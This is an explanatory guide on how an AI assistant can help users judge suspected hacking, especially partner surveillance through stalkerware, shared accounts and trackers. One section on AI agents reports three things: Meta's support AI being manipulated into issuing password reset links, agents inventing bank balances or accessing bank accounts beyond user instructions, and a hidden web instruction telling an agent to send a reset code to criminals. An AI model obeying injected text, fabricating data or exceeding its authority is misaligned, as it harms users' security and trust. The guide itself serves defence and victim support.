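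A recent password doesn't have to come from the recipient's device either. Malwarebytes' *Sextortion “I recorded you” emails reuse passwords found in disposable inboxes* describes emails that contained passwords from temporary email services whose inboxes anyone can read. The author guesses that the scammer had searched those inboxes. In an alert, the FTC calls the claims of webcam access "all talk" but warns that the sender may know a current password. An assistant can therefore tell the user that the recording almost certainly doesn't exist, and that any account still using that password is at risk.

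A blackmailer who produces a real private image, however, could be making a genuine threat. The image still doesn't prove that anyone hacked a device, because the victim may have sent it to someone they met online.

A web page can show a fake virus warning with a progress bar and a list of infections, but an ordinary page cannot scan the device for viruses. The page can often name the type of phone and the user's approximate city, which makes the warning look credible, but it gets these details from the browser and the internet address. Some warnings keep appearing after the user closes the page, usually because the user pressed "Allow" when a website asked to send notifications. The site now sends adverts that look like messages from the phone or an antivirus program.

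*My PC has 32,539 errors*, a paper by security researchers Harley, Grooten and colleagues, describes telephone support scammers who deliberately misinterpret the output of two Windows tools, Event Viewer and Assoc. Event Viewer shows a log of routine events, including minor errors such as a service that started late. A healthy computer can collect thousands of these, and the caller presents them as proof of infection. Assoc lists which program opens each type of file. One line contains a long identifier that also appears on other Windows computers, but callers have presented it as the computer's unique licence number to convince people that they are from Microsoft.

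A user who responds to one of these false warnings by letting the caller control the computer, installing a "cleaning" program or reading out a code may end up with a real compromise. The user's actions after the warning are therefore much more informative than the warning itself.

### Signs of actual access

The stronger signs have fewer innocent explanations, and most leave a record that the user can find.

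| Sign | Why it is stronger | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown device in an account's sign-in list | The service recorded a successful sign-in | An old phone, a second browser, a VPN |
| A changed recovery email address or phone number | Whoever controls it may be able to reset the password | A relative who helped to set up the account |
| An unfamiliar app with accessibility or administrator rights | Accessibility rights can let an app read the screen and press buttons, and administrator rights can make it harder to remove | A password manager, a screen reader, an employer's management app |
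| A rooted Android phone or a "jailbroken" iPhone | Someone removed restrictions that normally keep apps away from each other's data | A hobbyist, or a previous owner |
| Money that the user did not move | The bank has a record of the payment | A forgotten subscription, a family member, a stolen card number |
| A person who repeats private information | They learned it somehow | A mutual friend, a public post, a lucky guess |

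Sign-in lists differ in how much they show. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, an entry in ChatGPT's list may show the device or browser, an approximate location, the date and time, and whether the device is trusted. The time is often the easiest detail to check, because the user may know they were asleep then.

These signs also help to distinguish account compromise from device compromise. An unknown sign-in or a changed recovery address points to the account, while a rooted phone or a powerful unfamiliar app points to the device. Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) describes how attackers got Meta's AI support system to generate password reset links for Instagram accounts they did not own. Meta confirmed that the attackers had potentially compromised 20,225 accounts. Searching an owner's phone for spyware would not have revealed this attack.

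### Activity by the user's own AI agent

A user's own AI agent can now cause an unfamiliar sign-in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* explains that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, has been able to sign in to websites from a remote computer since 25 August 2026. It can stay signed in and keep working after the user's device is off. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a similar ability to its personal agents, called dots, on 2 December. Buzz Manchester, a local news site, reports that websites treat ChatGPT Work's visit as a sign-in from a new device. A user could therefore receive a sign-in alert caused by a task they requested that morning and forgot.

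In the cases documented so far, people were alarmed by what an AI agent told them. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal posts by employees of Meta, the maker of the personal agent Muse. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes one employee who got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She was sure that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that his Android version could read notifications by default, although Meta said that users have to opt in and that employees had different versions from the public.

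Another employee was asking about fishing and tides when Muse included two bank balances in its output unprompted. A member of Meta's AI team explained that the agent was making such things up, and that they tended to involve finances, security and safety. So an agent can alarm someone by displaying a real private message or a made-up bank balance even when nobody has broken into their device or accounts.

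AI agents may also explain some unfamiliar activity in bank accounts. *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some agents appear to have gone beyond their users' instructions. *Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that large US banks have been rewriting their terms to stop agents acting on their own.

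The type of activity can help distinguish an agent from an intruder. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI requires users to take over from a dot to change a password or transfer money, so a new password is harder to attribute to a dot than a new sign-in. A dot's Activity view also lists what it has done. But an agent's name there doesn't rule out an attacker, because the agent may have followed instructions hidden in a web page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, gives the example of a malicious comment that tells an agent to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a criminal's website.

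### A person who knows too much

An ex who quotes a private email, like one who knows about secret trips, almost certainly has some source of information, but it need not be spyware. The ex may have the email password or an old tablet that still receives the messages, or may have picked up an unlocked phone. The other person in the email exchange may also have shown them the message.

At the New York clinic, 14 clients had possible password compromises and three had potential spyware. If both lead to the same quotation equally often, someone who hears it is almost five times as likely to have a compromised password as to have spyware.

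What an ex knows can help show what they have access to. An ex who knows about the user's emails but is surprised by their text messages is more likely to have access to the email account than to the whole phone. An ex who quotes a note that the user typed on the phone and never sent or synced must have got it from the phone somehow. These clues are imperfect because people who spy on a partner can choose what to reveal.

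### Two worked updates

The clinic's figures can serve as rough base rates for someone who has left a controlling partner. To update a base rate, the assistant converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. The likelihood ratios here are assumptions, since no one has measured them.

| Step | Spyware, given a glitchy phone | Account access, given an ex who quotes a private email |
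|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3 in 44, about 7% | 14 in 44, about 32% |
| Odds | 3 to 41 | 14 to 30 |
| Assumed likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 10 |
| New odds | 3.6 to 41 | 140 to 30 |
| New probability | About 8% | About 82% |

The glitchy phone barely changes the estimate. Even a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability of spyware to only about 13%. The quoted email makes account access the leading explanation, but its probability depends heavily on the assumed ratio. A ratio of 3 would give 58%, and a ratio of 30 would give 93%.

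The base rates are uncertain too, and 32% may be too high for actual access because it includes passwords that an abuser may never have used. If the initial chance of account compromise were 2%, the same ratio of 10 would raise it to only about 17%. An assistant should use this arithmetic to decide what to take seriously, but should not tell a user "there is an 82% chance", because the ratio is invented.

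### Several signs with one cause

People often list several symptoms, and the list can seem more convincing than any one of them. Suppose the same person's phone is hot, slow and dim, charges slowly and drops calls. If each symptom has a ratio of 2, multiplying all five would give 32, which would raise the probability of spyware from 7% to 70%.

That calculation is wrong because overheating alone can cause the other four symptoms. Multiplying is valid only when the signs are independent, meaning that one sign doesn't make the others more likely, either among people with spyware or among people without it. A phone that is hot for any reason is likely to dim its screen and charge slowly. If the other four symptoms add no evidence beyond the heat, all five together have a ratio of 2, and the probability of spyware is about 13%.

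Signs with different innocent explanations reinforce each other. An unknown device signed in to an email account might be the user's old tablet, and an ex who quotes a private email might have heard about it from a friend. For both signs to be innocent, two unrelated things must have happened, whereas one stolen password would explain both.

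## How do abusive partners get into phones and accounts?

An abusive partner may already know the user's email password, which a stranger would have to steal, buy or trick the user into revealing. The partner may also share the user's home and has a reason to keep trying. Most security advice assumes a remote intruder who will move on to an easier target if the account is well protected.

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on focus groups with 39 survivors in New York and interviews with 50 professionals who worked with survivors. Participants described abusers who could pick up a partner's phone, knew enough personal history to answer security questions, and sometimes owned the phone or paid the bill. Shared children kept many couples in contact after they separated. At least seven survivors said the abuser always got back in, even when the survivor opened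 new accounts.

The researchers call this intruder a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). The abuser signs in with the correct password or passcode and then uses the same menus as the owner. Phones and websites register this as ordinary use, so a clean malware scan is weak evidence that nobody else has access.

### Passwords and security questions

Twenty-eight participants in the study described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was good, to show that their partner could trust them. Abusers later demanded passwords with threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house". At least 16 participants described abusers going through a device when the victim wasn't looking. An abuser who does this can also get into any account whose password is saved on the device.

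Another 26 participants reported that abusers had "hacked" accounts, usually by guessing the password or answering the security questions. Someone who writes "he hacked my email" may therefore be describing an abuser who knew the answer to a security question, such as the name of her first school. These counts include professionals describing their clients, so they are not rates among victims.

An abuser who gets into an account can lock the owner out. A case manager described a survivor who could not recover her Facebook account because the security codes went to a phone number the abuser controlled. Two-factor authentication only protects the person who receives the codes, so an assistant that recommends it should also suggest checking whose number is on the account.

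### Linked computers and shared cloud accounts

Many messaging apps let people read their messages on a computer as well as a phone. Someone who briefly has the unlocked phone may be able to link their own computer, which can then receive new messages without further access to the phone. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the app treats the linked computer as the account owner's. The most useful sign is an unfamiliar entry in the app's list of linked devices.

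If a phone copies its photos, messages and location to a cloud account, anyone who can sign in to that account may see them. *Privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of an abuser who follows someone's location from a laptop signed in to that person's iCloud account. The laptop may be one the couple used to share.

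A child's device can provide the same access. In their later clinic study, Freed and colleagues met a woman whose abuser had full access to her iCloud account through her child's iPad. They suggested she create a new account, but she did not want to lose hundreds of dollars' worth of music.

### Phone plans and children's phones

Twenty participants in *A Stalker's Paradise* described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's phone. One survivor's husband had put her phone in his name, and the phone company would not let her change it. The owner of a family plan may receive bills that list the victim's calls, and can often turn on location tracking. IAPP also describes abusers using the plan to cut off a partner's service for a few days as punishment.

 

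WomensLaw, a US legal information site, warns that abusers also misuse parental apps, either on a partner's phone or on a child's phone, where the apps can track the partner's location and conversations with the child. In at least ten cases in *A Stalker's Paradise*, abusers gave devices to the couple's children. One of the clinic's clients tried to get rid of her child's phone, but a court had ruled that the child was entitled to it.

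### Dual-use apps

An abuser can track someone's location with a phone finder or family-safety app that isn't hidden on the phone. Freed, Palmer and colleagues heard 47 accounts of abusers using such location services. In one, an abuser tracked a client's phone to the building where a case manager worked and kicked in the front door.

Users often recognise these apps and want to keep them, so asking about unfamiliar apps will miss many of them. Finding out who can see each app's data is more useful.

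### Stalkerware

Most stalkerware requires physical access to the unlocked phone, according to AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025*, a test of Android security apps done with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Installation can take less than a minute. An abuser can also give someone a phone with the software already on it, so a phone from the abuser deserves suspicion even if the box looks sealed.

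Depending on the product, stalkerware can read texts, view photos, track the phone's location, record calls and log what the user types. It sends this data to a website where the abuser can see it, so the abuser may never need to touch the phone again. The makers often protect their servers poorly, and several have exposed victims' data to the public.

Stalkerware usually removes its icon and runs in the background. Some products block access to the phone's settings or require a password to uninstall. One of the 17 products in the test stopped a security app from working properly.

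The two main kinds of phone differ in how an abuser gets this data:

- Android lets people install apps from outside Google's store. Google bans stalkerware from the store, so most of it now comes directly from the makers' websites.
- iPhones normally restrict where apps come from and what they can read from each other. An abuser may find it easier to sign in to the owner's iCloud account, which leaves no software on the phone for a scan to find. AV-Comparatives also lists an unknown configuration profile as a warning sign. Employers and schools use these profiles to manage iPhones, so one may be innocent.

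### Trackers and other devices

A Bluetooth tracker is a small tag that people attach to keys or luggage. Nearby phones pick up its signal and report its location to the owner. An abuser can hide one in a car or bag without access to the victim's phone, but it reveals only location.

The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *EFF and AV-Comparatives* (2025) suggests that people who track their partners may be switching from stalkerware to location tags. This is a guess based on finding slightly fewer stalkerware products to test than in 2020 and 2021, which the coalition says could also be due to pressure from regulators.

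Abusers can also monitor a home through its router, cameras or hidden recorders. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online shops that found more than 2,000 different devices suitable for spying on a partner.

### What 31 survivors believed and what consultants found

Freed and colleagues compared survivors' fears with what was on their devices. The 31 survivors brought 77 devices to sessions that lasted 30 minutes to two hours. Consultants asked about each survivor's concerns, drew a map of the people, devices and accounts involved, checked account settings and scanned most of the phones and tablets.

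Many clients believed that the abuser was listening to their calls or had hacked their phone. The consultants found important vulnerabilities for 14 of the 31 clients, and account security was the most common problem. They asked one question about how clients chose their passwords and found that eight had passwords the abuser knew or could guess. Four had accounts in use on the abuser's device or a questionable one.

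Some clients reasoned sensibly from incomplete information. One changed her password often, but her abuser kept regaining access, so she suspected spyware. The scan found none. She had been saving each new password in files that synced to a cloud account, which the abuser could probably read.

In other cases, the scans gave some support to clients' fears. A woman living in a shelter brought in a device wrapped in tinfoil because she thought her abuser could track it. He had bought it and set it up, and the scan showed that it was rooted. The consultants did not prove that he was tracking her, but she decided not to take it back to the shelter. In another case, the scan flagged an app that could turn the client's phone into a surveillance camera. The app had been bought while she was living with her abuser.

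In the two unexplained cases, the consultants told the clients that the tools could have missed something and that their abusers might be using other methods, such as following them in person.

### Abusers who claim to know everything

Freed, Palmer and colleagues found that most of the attacks they heard about needed only basic computer skills, although 11 of the 31 clients said their abuser had a technical background, an interest in technology or access to expert help. Survivors who could not see how an attack worked sometimes described the abuser's knowledge as magical.

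Abusers can encourage that impression. IAPP quotes Lana Ramjit, director of operations at the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York, on abusers who see what someone is watching on a shared Netflix account and then tell them, "I know everything you are doing." These abusers do have access to the account, but they claim to know far more than it shows them. This is a practitioner's observation, and none of these studies measured how often abusers exaggerate.

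When an abuser claims to have hacked a device, an assistant can help the user compare that claim with what the abuser actually knows. The National Network to End Domestic Violence suggests considering whether the abuser seems to know everything or only pieces of information. If every example concerns television, the Netflix account is a better place to start than the phone. Some abusers have technical skills, so the assistant shouldn't promise that the claim is a bluff.

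### How protective steps can cause escalation

People should usually change a password at once if a stranger has stolen it, but if an abusive partner has it, changing it can destroy evidence or make the partner's behaviour worse.

| Step | What the abuser may notice | What evidence may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a password | The old password no longer works | Entries in the list of signed-in devices |
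| Turning off location sharing | The map stops updating | The record of who could see the location |
| Removing stalkerware or resetting the phone | New data stops arriving | The software and its settings |
| Disabling a tracker | Its location stops updating | Information about who owns it |
| Leaving a family phone plan | The phone company may contact the account owner | Access to old bills |
| Blocking the abuser | Messages and calls go unanswered | Later threats that the victim could have saved |

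The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 gives survivors the right to remove their phones from a shared plan. But IAPP warns that the phone company may contact the account owner about the request, which could reveal that the survivor is planning to leave.

Published advice often overlooks these risks. Tabassum and colleagues checked 236 relevant web pages and found that 17.3% contained damaging guidance, such as advice to reset a device without first considering surveillance, evidence or the abuser's reaction. One page recommended deleting a harasser's voicemails. The researchers did not follow anyone who acted on the advice, so the figure doesn't show how often it leads to harm.

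Security software can create the same problem. In the stalkerware test, most products recommended immediate removal, and only Kaspersky's warned about the possible consequences. All of them displayed their alerts on the phone, where an abuser monitoring the screen might see them.

Leaving the abuser's access in place is dangerous too, because the abuser can keep reading messages or following the victim. An assistant should therefore explain the risk of removing that access without telling every survivor to wait.

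### Safety planning, safe devices and evidence

Safety planning means working out how an abuser may react and how to stay safe, preferably with a trained advocate. Freed and colleagues discussed three things with clients before a change:

1. What would the abuser discover?
2. What information would the abuser lose?
3. What would this particular abuser probably do next?

Some clients felt safe enough to make changes, while others decided to leave things as they were for now. One did not want to wait for her advocate, saying, "I prefer to change everything, and he gets mad". She planned to call the police if he did anything, and the consultants respected her decision. The consultants tried to describe what a step would do instead of telling clients to take it.

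An assistant can raise the same questions, but it doesn't know the abuser and can't be there if something goes wrong. Tabassum and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk, reversible steps. For example, using a safe device to view the list of signed-in devices usually changes less than removing a device from it, although signing in may trigger an alert.

A safe device hides the victim's research and conversations from software on the monitored phone, but the abuser may still notice changes the victim makes. For example, AV-Comparatives recommends changing important passwords from a safe device as an early step, but an abuser who tries the old password will find that it no longer works. A new phone also stops being safe if the victim signs in to an account that the abuser can read.

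Suddenly abandoning the monitored phone can also attract the abuser's attention. NNEDV's *Technology Safety Plan* notes that some survivors keep using the monitored phone but use a safer device for certain interactions.

Saving evidence needs similar care. One clinic client took a screenshot of an unknown sign-in to her iCloud account, and her phone was about to copy it to that same account, where the intruder might see it. The consultants suggested deleting the screenshot, including from the recently deleted photos. Photographing the screen with a safe device would have avoided this risk.

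Victims have good reason to store evidence where their abuser can't reach it. Nine survivors in *A Stalker's Paradise* said their abuser had found and deleted evidence. One had kept a journal of incidents on her phone. Her abuser claimed the phone needed an update, forced her to reveal the password and erased the journal.

It is usually best to record evidence before removing its source. AV-Comparatives puts preserving evidence at the end of its removal advice, after the factory reset, so someone who followed the list in order could lose the proof. A tracker can also be evidence. Scanning an unknown AirTag can reveal the last four digits of its owner's phone number, according to Apple documentation cited by Tabassum and colleagues. Evidence rules vary, so an advocate or lawyer can best advise on what a court will need.

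### Recognising a partner case the user has not declared

All of this depends on realising that a partner may be involved, which the user may not mention. Zou, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors*, searched 18,900 support cases at a large computer security company for terms linked to abuse and found 273 reports of attacks by another person. In 53 of these, the customer clearly identified the attacker as a current or former partner.

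The researchers note that some of the other cases may also have involved partners, because customers did not always say who the attacker was. Their search terms were also more likely to find cases involving spyware or former partners, so the 53 cases don't show how common partner abuse is among people who contact support.

Even when customers named a partner, support agents typically treated the problem as technical. They scanned for malicious software and often said the company's product would protect the customer. One customer had a restraining order against her ex-husband, who kept getting her passwords even though she had changed phones many times. The agent recommended installing the product on any new phone.

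Her message contains two clues that would matter even if she had not mentioned him. A restraining order suggests a known attacker, and a problem that follows someone from phone to phone suggests access through an account. Other clues include a phone that someone else bought or set up, a recent separation, a custody dispute, a request for evidence to give a lawyer, and fear of what will happen if "he" finds out. Each of these clues has other possible explanations. For example, an employer may have set up the phone, and a stalker may be a stranger.

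Zou and colleagues asked 17 professionals who work with survivors how support agents should respond. They recommended open questions such as "How do you think he is watching your activity?" They also advised agents to use the customer's own words, because someone who writes "my ex" may not be ready to hear "your abuser" or "domestic violence".

The professionals also advised agents to offer a referral whenever they saw warning signs, without first verifying the abuse. People who need a helpline may not otherwise find one, and anyone else can ignore the number. But some of the 11 support practitioners in the study worried about identifying survivors correctly, and one director wanted agents to remain neutral.

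The professionals' argument is stronger because an agent can offer a helpline without deciding who is telling the truth. An assistant can make the offer conditional by saying, "If someone close to you might be doing this, it may be safer to talk to an advocate before changing anything." It should add that the call may appear in the phone's history, so using a friend's phone could be safer.

### Who can be on either side

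Men are also victims, and women can be abusers. Zou and colleagues cite US figures in which more than a third of women and about a quarter of men had ever been raped, physically attacked or stalked by a partner. One customer in their study reported that a "soon-to-be ex-wife" had hired a hacker. Only one of the clinic's 31 clients was a man, so its findings may fit men less well. Evidence about same-sex couples is also more limited, since most of the relationships in *A Stalker's Paradise* were heterosexual. An assistant shouldn't guess anyone's gender from their role in the story.

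The person with access may be someone other than a partner. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the example of an elderly person abused by a relative who cares for them. Parents can also misuse monitoring apps, particularly on the phone of an adult son or daughter. Relatives can also give an abuser indirect access. For example, one clinic client still shared a phone plan with a close relative of her abuser.

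Sometimes the person asking for help is the abuser. When Tabassum and colleagues collected questions from a stalking forum, they set aside 242 that showed abusive intent and kept 2,797 from victims, so abusers wrote about 8% of the combined total. The share among an assistant's users could be quite different. An abuser may also pose as the victim to get into an account.

An assistant usually can't verify who is writing, but it can choose help that is harder to misuse. Explaining how people can check their own phones and accounts helps victims and gives an abuser little new power. Instructions for reading another adult's messages or secretly tracking their location would give an abuser what they need, even if the person asking claims to be the victim.

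## What should the assistant ask and check, and in what order?

An assistant can borrow much of the New York tech clinic's documented procedure for investigating a suspected hack, called "understand, investigate, advise". It mostly involves asking questions and reading settings pages. Havron and colleagues revised the procedure over 14 focus groups with 56 professionals, including social workers, police officers and lawyers.

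### The clinic's procedure

A consultation starts with the consultant asking what brought the client in. The consultant later records this chief concern in the client's own words, such as a fear that her phone is "tapped". Those words are worth keeping because the consultant may find a different problem. In one case, the security issue was unrelated to the client's concern, so fixing it would not have answered her question.

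The consultant then uses a standard questionnaire about common routes of access. It includes questions about whether the abuser knows or could guess any passwords, and who legally owns the devices and accounts. The researchers added five questions about children's devices after a social worker suggested asking whether children take their electronics on visits. The consultant lets the client talk first, then uses the questionnaire as a reminder to raise whatever the client has not mentioned.

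Clients often arrived with half a dozen devices, many accounts and a complicated history. To keep track, the consultant draws a "technograph", a map of how the devices, accounts and people connect. Suppose a child's tablet can receive the security codes for the mother's iCloud account, and the child spends weekends with the father. The map shows how he could get past two-factor authentication without touching her phone.

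Next, the consultant investigates by scanning phones and tablets for risky apps, then working through written guides to the settings of common services. The Google guide, for example, covers login history, location sharing, photo sharing and backups. The researchers checked 97 of the 105 devices by hand.

In the advice stage, the consultant explains what might be causing the problem and suggests photographing any evidence. Many clients left with their devices and accounts unchanged so they could first plan for the abuser's reaction. Eleven cases needed more research afterwards, and the team answered ten within a few days.

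Finally, the consultant writes a summary of the chief concern, the assessment, the results of the checks and the advice. An assistant can do the same, and should also list what nobody has checked. But Havron and colleagues kept their summaries internal and warned that, in some settings, an abuser's lawyers might subpoena such records. An abuser who can open the user's account could find a chat history even more easily.

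### Why the scanner flags ordinary apps

The clinic's scanner, ISDi (IPV Spyware Discovery; IPV is intimate partner violence), runs on the consultant's laptop and reads the phone's app list over a USB cable. The researchers chose this design because some spyware reports every new app, so installing an antivirus program could alert the abuser. They tested ISDi against six powerful spyware products. With five, the abuser could not tell that a scan had happened. The sixth could send system logs showing a USB connection, but only if the abuser requested them.

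ISDi deliberately flags dual-use apps, because abusers use them for surveillance and ordinary antivirus programs tend to ignore them. It gives each app a score by adding up weights:

- 1.0 if the app is on a list of known spyware
- 0.8 if it is on a list of dual-use apps
- 0.8 if it came from outside the official app store
- 0.3 if its name contains a word such as "spy" or "track"
- minus 0.1 if the phone's maker or network installed it.

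The researchers admit the weights are somewhat arbitrary. They preferred to flag too many apps rather than too few, because a consultant can dismiss an irrelevant app in seconds but may never find one the scanner missed.

The median phone or tablet had 170 apps. ISDi flagged 79 apps across all the devices, about one per device, and most of them were dual-use. The scan was useful because it narrowed a long list to one or two apps worth discussing. An assistant can do the same with a screenshot of an app list, provided it asks about the apps it picks out rather than announcing them as threats.

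### Questions before checks

Before any investigation, the user should call the bank if money is leaving an account, or the emergency services if someone is in immediate danger.

Otherwise, the assistant should first find out whether the user can talk safely on this device and whether they suspect a particular person. *A Digital Safety Dilemma* (Tseng, Freed and colleagues, 2021) describes the clinic's intake form for remote appointments, which asks whether the client has a safe device and a safe place to call from. The answers rarely stopped a consultation. Some clients switched to another device, such as a work laptop, and others weren't sure theirs was safe but chose to continue. An assistant can likewise explain the risk and let the user decide.

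Switching devices may not be enough, because many assistants sync conversations across a user's devices. If a user borrows a laptop but signs in to her usual chatbot account, the conversation may appear on the phone she was trying to avoid. She would do better to use the assistant without signing in, or with a new account.

When someone reports a virus warning on a web page, the assistant can just say that if they suspect someone they know, they should mention it before changing anything. It doesn't need to question them further about their relationships.

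The next questions are about the facts. The answers can't settle the matter, but several of them eliminate whole groups of explanations.

| Question | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| What did you see, and when did it start? | A problem that began after an update probably comes from the update. One that began after a repair or a visit makes whoever had the device more relevant. |
| Who has set up or handled the device, or known its passcode? | If nobody else has since a factory reset, ordinary stalkerware is unlikely. Account compromise is still possible. |
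| Did the problem follow you to a new device? | If so, software on the old one can't be the whole explanation. An account, a phone plan, a tracker or another person is more likely. |
| Did it continue after you changed the password? | The intruder may still be signed in, control the recovery address or be able to read where the new password is stored. Software on the device may also have captured it. |
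| Did you install anything, let someone control the device or read out a code? | If so, a fake warning may have led to a real compromise. |

After asking about a new device, the assistant should ask who supplied it, whether it uses the old account and who knows the passcode. An abuser may have supplied the phone, and setting it up with the old account carries over any compromise of that account. If the user bought the phone herself, created a new account and told nobody the passcode, but her ex still knows where she goes, a phone infection is a poor explanation. He may be using a tracker, or someone may be telling him.

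The assistant should ask one or two of these questions at a time and give a provisional answer alongside them. The professionals who advised the clinic warned against asking clients many questions in quick succession, and a frightened person who gets ten questions at once may not answer any.

### Looking before changing

Once the assistant has a rough idea of the cause, the user can check settings without changing them. Account sign-in lists should usually come first, because they take a few minutes to check, record actual sign-ins, and at the clinic revealed problems more often than the spyware scan did. Location sharing and linked messaging devices come next, followed by app permissions, trackers and finally a malware scan. The order should change if the facts suggest a different starting point. For example, someone who let a caller install a program should disconnect the computer from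 the internet and start with that program.

A user can often view these lists on a phone that is already signed in, which avoids a new sign-in alert. But software that records the screen would capture what the user views. If the user suspects such software, a safe device is better, even though signing in there may trigger an alert.

Apple's Safety Check brings together many of an iPhone's sharing settings. It requires iOS 16 or later and an Apple Account with two-factor authentication, according to Apple's *Safety Check for an iPhone with iOS 16 or later*. The Manage Sharing & Access option lets the user review people, apps and devices one at a time. Emergency Reset immediately stops sharing with everyone, so it is a poor choice for someone who only wants to review their settings. A Quick Exit button closes the screen but doesn't undo changes the user has already made.

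Apple's *Safety Check FAQ* lists what Safety Check covers, including location sharing, shared photos, passwords and notes, apps' access to the camera and microphone, and the phone numbers used to verify the account. Safety Check can't review non-Apple accounts, social media sharing or devices signed in to a different Apple Account, and it doesn't scan for spyware. Apple's safety guide covers configuration profiles and forwarding settings on separate pages, so the user should check those too.

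Google's device list is under "Security & sign-in" in a Google Account. Google's *See devices with account access* explains that background syncing counts as activity, so an unused tablet can appear recently active. Several sessions with the same device name may come from one device or several. Gmail has a more detailed page, described in Google's *Last account activity*, that shows the dates, times and IP addresses of recent use. It opens from the "Details" link at the bottom of Gmail on a computer.

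WhatsApp and Signal list linked computers and tablets in their settings. Even if the list is empty, someone could be reading the messages on the unlocked phone, or could have linked a computer earlier and since removed it.

Android phones can warn about an unknown Bluetooth tracker that is travelling with the user, and the user can also run a manual scan. A manual scan takes about 10 seconds and finds nearby trackers that are separated from their owner's device, according to Google's *3 ways unknown tracker alerts on Android help keep you safe*. A scan in the kitchen may therefore miss a tracker in a car parked down the street. It may also miss one whose owner is in the next room, which matters if the user lives with the person they suspect. A GPS tracker with its own mobile connection may not show up at all. Google's *Find unknown trackers* adds that the menu for manual scans keeps earlier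 alerts, which are worth checking in case the user dismissed one.

**Google Play Protect** is Android's built-in malware scanner, and whether it is on can be as informative as its scan results. Stalkerware makers often tell the installer to turn it off. If it is off and the user didn't turn it off, somebody else may have. If it is on, an abuser could still have turned it off and later turned it back on.

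Menus change between software versions. Apple's *Personal safety overview*, for instance, applies mainly to iOS 26, and many people have older phones. An assistant should name the setting to check, give the path it knows, and ask what the user sees if that path doesn't match their phone.

### What a clean scan proves

People want a scan to settle whether their device has been hacked. The best recent evidence on what a scan can detect is the 2025 stalkerware test by AV-Comparatives and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The testers bought 17 popular stalkerware products and installed each on a Samsung phone running Android 15, following its maker's instructions. They ran 13 security products against each one and counted a detection if the user would see a clear warning.

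The table gives the results and shows what a clean scan would mean for two people. Before the scan, one has a 7% chance of having stalkerware, roughly the rate of potential spyware at the New York clinic. The other has a 30% chance, an invented figure for someone with stronger evidence. The calculation assumes the product never raises a false alarm.

| Product | Detected, out of 17 | Chance after a clean scan, starting from 7% | Starting from 30% |
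|---|---|---|---|
| Malwarebytes | 17 (100%) | 0% | 0% |
| Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee | 16 (94%) | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Avast, Avira, F-Secure | 15 (88%) | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Norton, Sophos | 14 (82%) | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| G Data | 11 (65%) | 2.6% | 13% |
| Trend Micro | 10 (59%) | 3.0% | 15% |
| Google Play Protect | 9 (53%) | 3.4% | 17% |

Of 1,000 people with a 7% chance of having stalkerware, 70 have it. A scanner that detects 80% of cases finds 56 and misses 14. The other 930 people also get a clean result, so 14 of the 944 people with clean scans have stalkerware, or about 1.5%. If 300 of the 1,000 had it, the scanner would miss 60, and the chance of having stalkerware after a clean scan would be about 8%.

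The zeros for Malwarebytes are unreliable because a perfect score on only 17 test cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 80%, which would raise the zeros to 1.5% and 8%. The same uncertainty makes small differences between products meaningless. The gap between the top group and Play Protect is more convincing, and EFF (2025) finds Play Protect's score unsurprising because some stalkerware comes with instructions for disabling Play Protect.

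The assistant should also be careful with a positive result. AV-Comparatives published no false-alarm rate. If a scanner that detects 80% of infected phones also flagged 5% of clean ones, it would flag 56 infected phones and about 47 clean ones in the 7% group, so only 55% of its alarms would be correct. The label may not show what was found, because most products in the test used generic phrases such as "Potential unwanted app detected". The user should write down the app's exact name so that the assistant can work out what the app does.

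A clean scan also gives no evidence about most of the other explanations, such as an ex knowing the email password. The test covered only stalkerware on Android. The 7% figure is too high for phones alone, since two of the clinic's three finds were browser extensions on laptops. For a user who fears an ex, the scan should come late, and the assistant should explain beforehand how little a clean result would rule out. Installing a scanner may also alert the abuser.

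### Working without the device in hand

An assistant that can only exchange messages works much as the clinic did in 2020, when the pandemic closed its offices. Tseng, Freed and colleagues analysed 24 of the remote consultations that followed, all held by audio call. The consultants couldn't run ISDi, so clients read their lists of apps aloud.

The work became slower and less certain by phone. A team could check as many as seven devices in one in-person appointment, but only about one device or account in a phone appointment. Some of the delay came from describing screens. In one call, a consultant who used a Mac tried to direct a client to the Settings button on a Windows laptop, and neither could work out what the other was looking at. Another client struggled to enter her password because her hands were shaking.

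The consultants made up for lost time with written guides and follow-up emails, which they estimated added two or three hours of work per case. An assistant can produce such guides instantly. It can also accept screenshots, which the clinic's audio calls did not allow. But it can't hear distress in a client's voice or bring her caseworker into the call.

Remote consultations kept much of their value because the interview and account checks had always produced most of the findings. They were weakest at determining whether clients had spyware, which was the main concern for many, although consultants told them it was rare. One client asked whether the team could detect spyware or was "just helping me avoid it". An assistant should say early that it can't confirm or rule out spyware from a description.

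One conversation may not be enough. Tseng, Sabet and colleagues (2022) report in *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence* that a clinic's single, anonymous one-hour appointments often left devices unchecked, and that clients who returned could not see the same consultant. The clinic then assigned each client one consultant, who kept in touch by phone, text and email. An assistant with memory can offer some of that continuity, but this means storing a record that someone else might read.

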